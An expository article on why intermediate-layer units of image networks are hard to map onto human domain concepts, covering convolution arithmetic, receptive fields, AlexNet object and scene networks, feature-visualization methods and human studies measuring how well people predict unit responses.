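# Why intermediate-layer features of deep networks are hard to map onto human domain concepts

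## Units, feature maps and domain concepts

A deep neural network for images takes in the pixel values of a picture and computes a description of it, such as the word "bedroom" or the probability of a disease. It does this through a stack of layers. Each layer performs a set of calculations on the numbers from the layer below and passes the results to the layer above. The layers between input and output are called *intermediate layers*. People choose the network's inputs and desired outputs, but they don't choose what the intermediate layers compute. Training determines what they compute by adjusting millions of numerical weights until the network's descriptions are right more often. As a result, the intermediate layers respond to patterns that nobody named in advance.

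Researchers have long asked what those patterns are. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) complained that much of computer vision used its networks as a black box, and they listed "exactly what has been learned" among their main concerns. The question gets harder when a radiologist, an ecologist or a chess player wants the answer in the vocabulary of their field.

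### From pixels to a feature map

Much of the research on this question concerns convolutional networks, whose basic part is the filter: a small grid of weights that slides across the image. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel value under it and adds up the products. Take a patch of five by five pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright, and a filter of three by three weights:

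```
Patch          Filter       Sums       Activations
0 0 0 1 1      -1 0 1       0 3 3      0 2 2
0 0 0 1 1      -1 0 1       0 2 2      0 1 1
0 0 0 1 1      -1 0 1       0 1 1      0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers nine dark pixels, and the sum is 0. One step to the right, its right-hand column covers three bright pixels and its left-hand column three dark ones, so the sum is 3. Further down, the bright area ends, and the sums fall to 2 and then 1. The layer then adds a constant, the bias (here −1), and replaces negative results with zero, which gives the grid on the right. This filter responds where the image brightens from left to right. If the bright and dark sides were swapped, the sums would be zero or negative, and the final grid would be all zeros.

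One filter together with its bias is a *unit*, which many papers call a neuron. The number a unit outputs for a given image at a given position is its *activation*, and the grid of its activations over all positions is its *feature map*. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, write the activation of unit *u* for image *x* at position *p* as *a<sub>u</sub>*(*x*, *p*). Because the layer applies the same weights everywhere, a unit responds to its pattern wherever the pattern appears, and the feature map shows where. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps. The word "feature" is less precise, since some authors use it for an activation and others for the pattern that causes one.

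The filter above is hand-made. In a real network, the weights start out random and training adjusts them. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, shows this with a filter of just two weights. It first sets them by hand to 1 and −1 to make an edge filter, which it uses to produce a feature map. It then starts again from random weights and, using only the image and the desired map, corrects them a little at a time to reduce the error. After ten rounds, one run arrives at about 1.04 and −0.93. Anyone can recognize an edge filter from these two weights, but with more weights this very soon becomes impossible.

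### What depth adds

Suppose a second layer applies a three-by-three filter to the activations in the example, with weights of 1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and −1 along the bottom. The filter gives 4 for the grid above, but 0 for the map of an edge that runs the full height of the patch, because the top and bottom rows cancel. So this second-layer unit responds to a vertical edge that stops partway down. Its output depends on all 25 pixels of the patch, although its filter has only nine weights.

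The part of the image that can affect a unit's activation at one position is the unit's *receptive field*. It grows with every layer, and faster when a layer moves its filter in steps of more than one pixel (the step is the stride). Pooling layers add to the growth. They have no weights and, in the max-pooling version, simply keep the largest activation in each small window, which shrinks the map and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. For a network whose layers form a single chain, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the width of the field as

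$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where *k<sub>l</sub>* is the width of the window in layer *l* and *s<sub>i</sub>* the stride of layer *i*. Each layer, in other words, adds its window width minus one, multiplied by all the strides beneath it.

AlexNet, the convolutional network that beat all earlier methods on the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012, is a good running example because the best-known comparison of object and scene networks used it. It is small and old by current standards. The numbers of units and the map sizes in the table come from that comparison, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014). The windows and strides come from Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, and the last column follows from the formula.

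| Layer | Units | Feature map | Window, stride | Receptive field (pixels across) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 55×55 | 11×11, 4 | 11 |
| pool1 | 96 | 27×27 | 3×3, 2 | 19 |
| conv2 | 256 | 27×27 | 5×5, 1 | 51 |
| pool2 | 256 | 13×13 | 3×3, 2 | 67 |
| conv3 | 384 | 13×13 | 3×3, 1 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 13×13 | 3×3, 1 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 13×13 | 3×3, 1 | 163 |
| pool5 | 256 | 6×6 | 3×3, 2 | 195 |

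Above pool5 come two layers of 4,096 units each, which have no positions at all, and then the output with one number per category.

The fifth convolutional layer, conv5, is the last one with a 13×13 map. It has 256 units, so each image produces 256 × 169 = 43,264 activations there. Each activation can depend on a square up to 163 pixels wide, slightly over half the area of a 224×224 input. This is an upper bound because it includes every pixel that could affect the activation, however slightly. Still, a field of that size can contain a face or a lamp, while the 11-pixel-wide fields of conv1 fit an edge or a blob of colour.

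Reading the weights no longer helps at this depth. A filter above the first layer has a separate grid of weights for each feature map it takes in. In the original AlexNet, which ran on two graphics processors, a conv5 filter took in 192 of the 384 maps below it, so it had 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights. A reader could inspect them all, but each weight multiplies the map of a conv4 unit that has no name either, and the same is true at each layer below, down to the pixels.

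### Vision transformers

Many recent networks use patches and vectors where AlexNet uses filters. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts the image into squares, typically of 16×16 pixels, and turns each into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smallest version the paper describes. A 224×224 image becomes 14 × 14 = 196 vectors. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from all the patches. The network computes the weights anew for each image. A small network then processes each vector separately. One of the 768 numbers, followed across the grid of patches, behaves much like a feature map, and the term "unit" can keep its meaning. The term "receptive field" is mostly no longer useful, because attention connects every patch with every other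 from the first layer on.

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, regard vision transformers as substantially harder to understand than convolutional networks, partly because attention obscures how information flows between hundreds of patches. Their intermediate layers still matter in practice. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026), a paper on estimating depth from a single photograph, describes a common recipe for tasks that need an answer at every point of the image, which is to build on the vectors from four evenly spaced layers, such as layers 3, 6, 9 and 12 of a twelve-layer network.

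### Object labels and scene labels

What a network's layers come to hold depends on the training data, and two collections of photographs dominate this literature.

ImageNet sorts pictures by the nouns of WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. In August 2014, ImageNet held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 headings (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The yearly contest built on it uses 1,000 categories, and each photograph in the classification task has one label. The categories tend to be things one can draw a box around. In 2011, the organisers added a task that required locating the object and dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" because they were too hard to localise. A network trained on these labels is an *object-centric network*.

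The Places dataset labels images by their surroundings. Its categories come from a list of words that could complete a sentence like "I am in a place". *Places* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) reports 10,624,928 images in 434 categories, checked by paid online workers. Researchers mostly train on subsets with 205 or 365 categories, and a network trained this way is called a *scene-centric network*. In ImageNet, "elevator" is an object, while in Places its meaning depends on whether the photographer is at the elevator door, inside the elevator or in the lobby. Scene categories also lack sharp boundaries. Workers kept putting pictures of canyons under "mountain", and there is no clear point at which a field with trees becomes a forest.

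In 2014, Zhou and colleagues compared two networks with the same AlexNet architecture, one trained from scratch on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and the other on 2.4 million from Places. The design is attractive because it holds the architecture fixed, but the scene network also had nearly twice as many training images and about a fifth as many categories (205 against 1,000).

Places and ImageNet provide labels only for the network's output. A Places photograph is labeled "bedroom" with no mention of the bed, and an ImageNet photograph of a bus has no label for the wheels. Training compares the label with the network's prediction and changes every earlier unit in whatever way reduces the error. Scene networks nevertheless develop units that respond to particular objects, an observation that started much of this research. Some newer networks are trained without labels, so experts' terms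 play no part in their training. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a large vision transformer trained on images alone, and identifies histopathology, medical imaging and remote sensing as fields where labels are often scarce and models of this kind have already proved useful.

### Concepts and domain terms

A *concept* here is a property that people can recognise and agree on across images, whether or not they have a word for it. Examples are "red", "striped", "wheel" and "kitchen". An edge that stops partway down is also a concept, because most people could pick it out after a few examples, even without a name for it.

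A *domain term* is narrower, being a word whose meaning the experts in a field agree on. "Pleural effusion", for example, means fluid in the space between the lung and the chest wall, and radiologists expect one another to understand exactly that. The Fleischner Society, an association of chest imaging specialists, publishes a glossary to maintain such agreement. Bankier, MacMahon and colleagues (2024), in *Fleischner Society*, explain the latest edition partly by the stricter wording that structured reports and database searches require. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *Fleischner Society updates thoracic imaging glossary of terms*, notes that the new edition replaces those of 1984, 1996 and 2008, discards obsolete terms, redefines others whose use had drifted, and offers its definitions as a consensus proposal rather than strict rules. The meaning of a domain term matched to a unit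 can therefore shift slightly over time.

There is also no reason in principle why a network's features should match human concepts. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a face. We expect its meaningful parts to be the eyes, nose and mouth because these have functions for us, so we have named them. The parts most useful for recognition might be quite different, and since the pieces of a face always appear in much the same arrangement, many ways of dividing it would work about equally well. Training selects for low error, which any of these divisions can achieve. This argument suggests that a match is more likely for scenes, because the furniture in a bedroom can stand almost anywhere and objects are natural parts to reuse across different kinds of room.

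People still try to match features to concepts for several reasons, one of which is to check a single decision. If a network flags an effusion, the radiologist would like to know whether it responded to the appearance of fluid or to something else in the film. Heat maps help by marking the important region of an image, but a bright patch over the base of the lung doesn't show which property of that area mattered. Bau and colleagues distinguish such methods, which concern where a network looks, from the study of units, which concerns what it is looking for.

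Another motive is to find shortcuts. A network trained to recognise collapsed lungs might respond to the drainage tube that doctors insert as treatment, and a network for bird species might respond to water. Both would score well on pictures like those in training and fail elsewhere. Kim and colleagues present repairing such spurious correlations as the practical use of their method. Some people also hope to learn from the model, because a network that outperforms specialists may rely on a pattern they have overlooked. This last aim conflicts with the others, because the field will not yet have a term for a pattern that is new to it.

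### From an activation to a usable explanation

Whatever the motive, the analysis starts from the same data, which for conv5 is 43,264 numbers per image. Turning these numbers into something an expert can use takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before.

To name what a unit detects, a researcher first finds out what makes it respond, for example by collecting the photographs that produce its highest activations. A person or program then proposes a name for what the photographs have in common. This name is only a hypothesis, and it needs a test on images that played no part in choosing it, to check that the unit responds when the named thing is present and stays low when it is absent. A stronger test is ablation, which means switching the unit off to see whether the network's output changes as the name would predict. A name can fail these tests because it was badly chosen,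 or because the unit responds to several unrelated things, in which case the thing to name may be a combination of units.

The last step is to show the explanation to an expert and measure whether it helps with the expert's own task. An explanation can pass every earlier test without helping. For example, "grey gradient near the lower edge" might be an accurate name for a unit, confirmed on thousands of X-rays, but a radiologist might learn nothing about the patient from it.

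## How a unit's response is turned into a picture

A conv5 unit outputs 169 numbers for each image, and nobody can tell from the numbers alone what it responds to. Researchers therefore look for pictures that show what activates it strongly. They can search existing photographs, trace an activation back to the pixels that caused it, or compute a new image. Since 2020 they have also measured how much people learn from these pictures, and have mostly found that they learn less than expected.

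### Top-activating images

The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network, record the unit's activation for each, and look at the images that activate it most. Zhou and colleagues did this with about 200,000 images, roughly half of objects and half of scenes, so that neither of their two networks was tested only on the kind of image it was trained on.

A unit outputs a whole feature map, so ranking images by its response requires reducing each map to one number. Ranking by the highest activation favours images with a single strong instance of the pattern, such as one lit lamp in a dark room, while ranking by the average over all positions favours images that the pattern fills, such as a brick wall. The position of the highest activation also shows where to crop the image. *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2014)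 cites work from 2013 that already presented units as sets of such crops.

The images are real and the unit does respond to them, which is an advantage over some later methods. But a photograph contains many things. Lamps stand next to beds, so a lamp unit and a bed unit may share many of their top images. The method is also limited to the images in the collection. If the collection holds only holiday photographs, a unit that responds to fluid in the chest will appear to respond to something else. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists missing informative images among the method's weaknesses, along with the computation needed to run a large collection for every unit.

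### Covering the image piece by piece

Cropping helps only if the crop is small. The theoretical receptive field of a pool5 unit is 195 pixels wide, which is most of a 224-pixel image. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured which part of the field actually affects the unit's response.

In one study, researchers took the images that activated a unit most and, in each one, covered a square of 11×11 pixels with a random patch. They ran the altered image through the network and measured how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this, moving the patch 3 pixels at a time, until they had covered the whole image, which took about 5,000 copies per image. A large change means that the covered pixels were important, so the changes form a map of importance, called a discrepancy map. Because the unit peaks at a different place in each image, they centred each map on its peak before averaging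 the maps. The area that stands out in the average is the unit's empirical receptive field.

| Layer | Theoretical width (pixels) | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

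In pool5, the measured receptive field is about 72 pixels wide and covers only 14% of the theoretical area. It is nearly the same size in both networks, whatever their units respond to.

The numbers depend somewhat on the procedure. An 11×11-pixel patch can't hide a whole lampshade, and if either of two eyes is enough to activate a unit, covering one may change very little. Averaging also assigns each unit a single field, although the region that matters can vary. *FAME* (2026) examined the 7×7 feature map of a much deeper network, ResNet-101, and found that different positions corresponded to image regions of different size and coverage. Many heat-map methods just enlarge the feature map to fit the image and overlay it, which can mislead, according to *FAME*.

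### Working back from one activation

Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2014, takes one run forwards and one back through the network, whereas occlusion takes thousands of runs per image. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the activations of some layer and reconstructs the layer below, then the one below that, until it reaches the pixels. To reverse a convolution, it places a copy of each filter at every position, multiplied by the activation there, and adds up the copies. It sets negative values to zero between layers, as the network does. To reverse max-pooling, it puts each value back where the maximum came from, so it has to record those positions during the forward run.

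The edge filter from the previous section (−1, 0, 1 in each row) shows why this works. An activation of 2 adds a column of −2s on the left and a column of 2s on the right to the reconstruction, producing a picture of an edge in the right place.

Gradient methods measure how much the activation would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes this for all pixels. Both kinds of method describe a single image and, like heat maps, mainly show where the important part is. This can still be useful for finding shortcuts. For one photograph of a mousetrap, Yu and colleagues found that the reconstruction from the last layer kept mainly the head of a mouse, which they attributed to mice and mousetraps appearing together so often.

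### Computing an image from scratch

Activation maximisation does without photographs. It treats the image itself as the unknown and looks for the one that activates the unit most:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \bar a_u(x), \qquad \bar a_u(x) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} a_u(x,p)$$

where *P* is the number of positions on the feature map. The search usually starts from random noise. At each step it computes the gradient of the activation with respect to every pixel and moves the image a little in that direction:

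$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial \bar a_u(x)}{\partial x}$$

with a small step size *η*. For a single position of the edge filter, the gradient is the filter itself, so every step darkens the left column and brightens the right one. Deeper in the network the gradient changes with the image, and there are many peaks. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out that the search can only hope for a local maximum, which means that different starting images may give different pictures.

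The advantage of synthetic images is that nothing appears in them merely because it happened to be in a photograph. Photographs that show a dog's eye nearly always show its face too, but a synthetic image can in principle contain the eye alone.

In practice the plain version produces something close to static. *Probing the Probes* (2025) describes high-frequency artefacts like those in adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that fool a network. The unit does respond strongly to such a pattern, but a person sees nothing in it. Researchers therefore add a preference for images that resemble photographs, known as a prior or regulariser. In the simplest case it is a penalty *R*(*x*) on unnatural images, with a weight *λ*:

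$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\bar a_u(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) reviews methods for turning a unit's response into a picture. Early methods penalised differences between neighbouring pixels or repeatedly blurred the image. Others shifted, rotated or rescaled the image at random between steps, so that only patterns robust to such changes remained. The most widely used method, which Olah and colleagues published in 2017, adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels. MACO, from 2023, fixes the strength of each frequency at the value for a typical photograph and adjusts only the phases, which determine where things appear. Another group of methods uses a generative network to produce the image.

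All of these methods add something to the picture that did not come from the unit. Görgün and colleagues note that when a generative network is used, nobody can tell which parts of the picture are due to the network under study and which to the generator. Realistic fur, for example, may be something the generator always produces. The influence of hand-designed penalties is less obvious, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* warns that they too may introduce outside biases. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment with 174 participants in four visualisation conditions, in which both the visualisation method and the network affected how well people guessed which of two images would activate a unit more strongly.

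*VITAL* adjusts an image until its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a set of real reference images, rather than maximising the unit's response. For an intermediate unit, the reference images are the crops that activate it most. The method gives less weight to activations that are irrelevant to the unit, so the picture for a unit that responds to beaks leaves out the grass behind the bird.

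Görgün and colleagues also tested output units by feeding pictures generated for ImageNet categories back into the ResNet-50 used to produce them. The network assigned the intended category to 29% of the MACO pictures, 21% of those from the 2017 method and 99.9% of *VITAL*'s. So with the older methods, a picture computed to maximise one category's score usually scored higher for another. *VITAL* also did better than MACO in a study with 58 people. The result for intermediate units is weaker than it looks, because participants rated how closely the picture matched the unit's top crops, and *VITAL* uses crops of that kind as its target.

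### Pictures that mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a synthesized picture could completely misrepresent what a unit responds to. They added a few units to Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet), an image classifier. One of these units distinguished photographs from images still being synthesized, which is easy because synthesis starts from noise. A feather unit in the altered network still responded to feathers in photographs, but its synthesized picture showed a doughnut. Applying the same method to the whole last layer scrambled all its pictures but lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different manipulation made 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 all produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

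Few people have a motive to do this, as Geirhos and colleagues concede, although a company facing an outside audit might. Their next experiment is more worrying because it used an Inception-V1 that nobody had tampered with. They chose output units, whose intended categories are known, and compared how a synthetic "cat" and photographs of cats activate each earlier layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. The synthetic pictures' similarity to the photographs stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. This means the network processes a synthetic cat largely differently from a photograph of a cat, even though both activate the cat unit.

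The experiment tests only the 2017 visualisation method on one network, and it provides no direct evidence about pictures of intermediate units. It's still good evidence against treating a synthetic picture as an account of how the network handles photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend such pictures for exploring a network but advise against using them to confirm a hypothesis about it.

### Why a picture is not yet an explanation

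Even a faithful picture shows only what activates a unit most strongly. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that a pattern that takes the unit to 70% of its maximum may never appear in any picture. Most of a unit's activations in ordinary use are below that level.

Geirhos and colleagues turned this worry into a theorem. Let *f*(*x*) be the unit's activation for image *x*, and suppose someone knows its highest and lowest values and the images that produce them. Asked to predict *f* for a new image, this person can always guess the midpoint, and then

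$$\left|f(x) - \frac{f_{\max}+f_{\min}}{2}\right| \le \frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

This guess requires no understanding, because it is the same for every image. By the theorem, no other way of using the two extreme images can guarantee a smaller error. For every function, there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently in between, even if we know that the function is a neural network. This is a worst-case result, so actual units may be much easier to predict, but experiments are needed to find out whether they are.

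A viewer also has to interpret the picture. Suppose a unit's pictures all show something yellow and black, striped and furry. The unit might respond to the colours, the stripes, the fur or some combination, and because these features occur together, the pictures fit each explanation equally well. A viewer may label the unit "bee" without noticing the other explanations.

Human judgement can enter even earlier, when someone chooses which picture to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the method to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, the run with the highest activation did not produce the most face-like picture. The paper recommends choosing the representative picture by eye. That is sensible when one already knows what the region responds to, but for an unknown unit it favours pictures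 that people recognise easily.

### Testing the pictures on people

If a picture explains a unit, someone who has seen it should be able to predict the unit's response to other images. Borowski and colleagues built the first such test for intermediate layers, using Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that activate a unit very strongly and others that activate it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were either photographs or synthetic pictures made with the 2017 method.

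With synthetic reference images, people chose correctly in 82% of trials, where chance was 50%. With photographs, which the researchers had meant only as a baseline, people chose correctly in 92% of trials and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. This first experiment had only ten participants. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, people again did better with photographs, and lay people did not differ significantly from people who knew convolutional networks. With just one reference image, accuracy dropped to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthetic images.

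Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how a network handles natural images, which seems right for a radiologist or an ecologist. A bigger limitation is that the test images came from opposite ends of the activation range, to make the task as easy as possible.

The synthetic pictures might still be better at isolating causes, their supposed advantage. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 online participants. Participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a 90×90-pixel square covered. In one copy, the square was placed to lower the unit's activation as much as possible, and in the other, as little as possible. Participants had to say which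 copy activated the unit more.

Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic references, 66% to 67% with photographs and several other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. Always choosing the version that left the main object uncovered would have been right 63% of the time. References therefore raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points, and synthetic ones were no better than photographs at showing what made a unit respond. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and did only slightly better than the online participants, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores. Results also varied widely between units. One that appeared to respond most to yellow and black was easy, but for many others people were close to guessing.

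Both experiments used Inception-V1, a network from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the choice between two photographs with nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks, which included vision transformers, had 6.8 million to 89 million weights and were trained on about one million to 400 million images. Accuracy with photographs was around 80% for all nine. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, and some of the latest seemed slightly harder, although there was reason to expect improvement because a larger network has more units and might not need to use one unit for several things. Photographs beat synthetic pictures for every network.

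The most important result came from a harder version of the task, in which Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the extreme test photographs for two of the networks with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. These photographs still activate the unit more than almost all other images do. Accuracy dropped steeply when the references were photographs, and it was close to chance when they were synthetic pictures. The accuracies of 80% and 90% therefore hold only for the images that produce a unit's most extreme activations.

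### Human studies since 2025

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found that even those figures were too high. It repeated the 2023 task for two of the same networks but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants could apparently solve some trials by elimination, without knowing what the unit responds to. If the weakly activating references all show corn, for example, the photograph of corn is probably the wrong answer.

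The size of this bonus differs between networks, so comparing their raw scores is misleading. In 2023, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%, but ViT-B/32 is ahead by three or four points when each score is measured from that network's own baseline.

Colin and colleagues then replaced the choice between two images with tasks that people couldn't solve by elimination. Participants saw a synthetic picture, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps marking the active regions. Some clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. Others wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features came from six vision transformers. Each was a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into separate patterns, so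 the scores don't carry over directly to single units.

Clicks are scored so that chance is 50 and a perfect click is 100. Since nobody knows a feature's true location, the researchers estimated it with a heat-map method called RISE and checked the results with another, HSIC. Agreement measures how similarly different people described the same feature.

| Network | Training | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
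| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B | category labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | category labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B, trained on ordinary category labels, beats all four of the newer general-purpose networks, whichever heat map method is used. But CLIP and DINOv3 beat the smaller ViT-S when the heat maps come from HSIC. Six networks are too few to support Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to performance on other tasks. The correlations between interpretability and performance on classification and segmentation are all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, and with so few networks we can't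 tell a fairly strong relationship from none.

Networks whose features are active in small, well-defined regions got higher scores (a correlation of 0.91 with the clicks). In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among single units and found no reliable relationship, so the pattern may hold between networks without helping anyone find the units within a network that are easy to interpret.

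Asking people for more than a choice between extremes takes a lot of their time. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 participants first named a feature from five top images and then rated 16 patches in each of ten images as low, medium or high. Half of those ten images were random, so the task also covered ordinary activations. Participants took 25 minutes on average to do this for two features, one for bare branches and one for water.

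People's self-reported confidence in their descriptions of a feature is a poor substitute for measuring how much those descriptions agree. In the study by Colin and colleagues, people were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features but agreed least on them.

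## What an object network and a scene network hold in their layers

It's hard to predict how one unit will respond to a new photograph, even with good pictures of what activates it. Comparing two whole networks is easier because it only requires knowing roughly what kinds of things their units respond to. Zhou and colleagues compared their two AlexNets this way in 2014. The object network picks the right category out of 1,000 for 57.4% of test photographs, and the scene network picks the right one out of 205 for 50.0%.

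### The difference begins around conv4

To see where the two networks diverge, Zhou and colleagues ran both on 100,000 object photographs from ImageNet's test set and 108,000 scene photographs from SUN, an older scene database. For each layer, they picked the 100 photographs that produced the highest average activation. If a layer responded equally to both kinds, about 48 of its 100 would be object photographs.

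At pool2, the object network had 55 and the scene network had 47. The two differed clearly from conv4 on, and at fc7, the last layer before the output, the object network had 78 and the scene network had 24.

This measure is crude because it doesn't show which patterns caused the activations. The object network had also trained on photographs from the same source as half the collection, so its preference may partly reflect their framing or style. But a network trained on very different data gives a similar result. In *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) examined a network trained on 600,285 video frames from a camera worn by one small child, paired with what adults said to the child at the time. Its early layers responded to photographs much like those of an ImageNet network and of CLIP, which learns to match images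 with their captions. Its last layer had very little in common with any layer of either network, and held fewer object and scene concepts than the ImageNet network's last layer.

Someone looking for colours or edges can therefore use almost any of these networks. For anything more specific, the training data matter.

### Removing objects until the scene is lost

To find out what the scene network needs to recognise a scene such as a bedroom, Zhou and colleagues took photographs that it classified correctly and removed one region at a time, always the region whose loss lowered the correct category's score the least. They stopped when the network got the category wrong. The image left at that point, called the minimal image, contains roughly the least the network needs to classify the scene correctly.

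An algorithm first divided the photographs into regions. Repeating the procedure on SUN photographs in which people had outlined every object made it possible to count the objects that remained.

| Scene | How often each object survived |
| --- | --- |
| Bedroom | bed 87%, wall 28%, window 21% |
| Bookstore | bookcase 96%, books 68%, shelves 67% |
| Art gallery | paintings 81%, pictures 58% |
| Amusement park | carousel 75%, ride 64%, roller coaster 50% |

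Beds are large, but walls are too, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the procedure finds only one small set of regions per photograph, and removing regions in a different order might leave another set that works equally well. It also tests only the network's output, which could depend on the bed through hundreds of units, none of them specific to beds.

### Asking people to name the units

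Zhou and colleagues therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the units one by one. For each unit, a worker saw the 60 images that activated it most, each reduced to the region that mattered (the covering experiments had supplied its size). The worker typed a word or phrase for what the images had in common, with no list to choose from, and marked the images that didn't fit. The worker then assigned the phrase to one of six levels, from concrete visual properties up to whole places:

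- simple elements and colours ("horizontal lines", "blue")
- materials and textures ("wood")
- regions and surfaces ("road", "grass")
- object parts ("head", "leg")
- objects ("car", "person")
- scenes ("kitchen", "corridor")

To guard against careless work, the task included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers could submit only after marking these as wrong.

A unit's precision is the share of images that fit the phrase. If the phrase is "lamp" and 45 of 60 images show lamps, the unit's precision is 75%. About 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%, and Zhou and colleagues compared the two networks on only those units.

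In both networks, colours and simple elements are most common in the early layers, and objects and scenes become more common later. The scene network has more units for objects and scenes, while the object network has more for colours, simple elements and object parts, with the parts peaking around conv4. The scene network has more object units even though only the object network had labels for objects, probably because each network builds its categories out of smaller pieces, such as the objects in a bedroom or the parts of a dog.

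Precision on the top 60 images is a lenient test because it doesn't measure how many lamps fail to activate the lamp unit, or what the unit responds to at the moderate activations that people find hard to predict. The scene network's larger training set alone might also explain why it has more object units.

Later work makes that less likely. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues replaced the workers with an automatic labelling method and compared networks of five designs. Training on Places again produced units for more distinct concepts than training on ImageNet, including when the version of Places had 1.6 million photographs and ImageNet had 1.2 million. They also retrained the scene AlexNet three times from different random weights and got similar numbers of concepts, so the difference is probably not an accident of one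 training run.

### Why lamps, buildings and dogs

In pool5 of the scene network, Zhou and colleagues counted 15 units for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for lamps. The lamp units respond to different types of lamp, and the people units differ in the size of the figures or in what the people are doing. In the same layer, the object network has 15 units for dogs and several more for dogs' bodies and legs, which is consistent with the many animal categories in ImageNet.

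The scene network may have learned these objects rather than others because they are the most common, or because they best tell scenes apart. A bed, for example, separates bedrooms from most other rooms, while a wall is little help in identifying a scene. Zhou and colleagues tested both explanations on 8,220 SUN photographs from the same 205 scene categories, with every object outlined. They measured frequency by counting how often each object appears. To measure usefulness, they calculated how well each object on its own identifies each scene category, then counted the categories for which it was the best clue.

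The number of units per object had a correlation of 0.54 with the object's frequency and 0.84 with its usefulness. This favours usefulness as the explanation, but not conclusively. The two measures overlap, because a common object has more chances to be the best clue for some category. The frequencies also come from SUN rather than from the photographs the network trained on.

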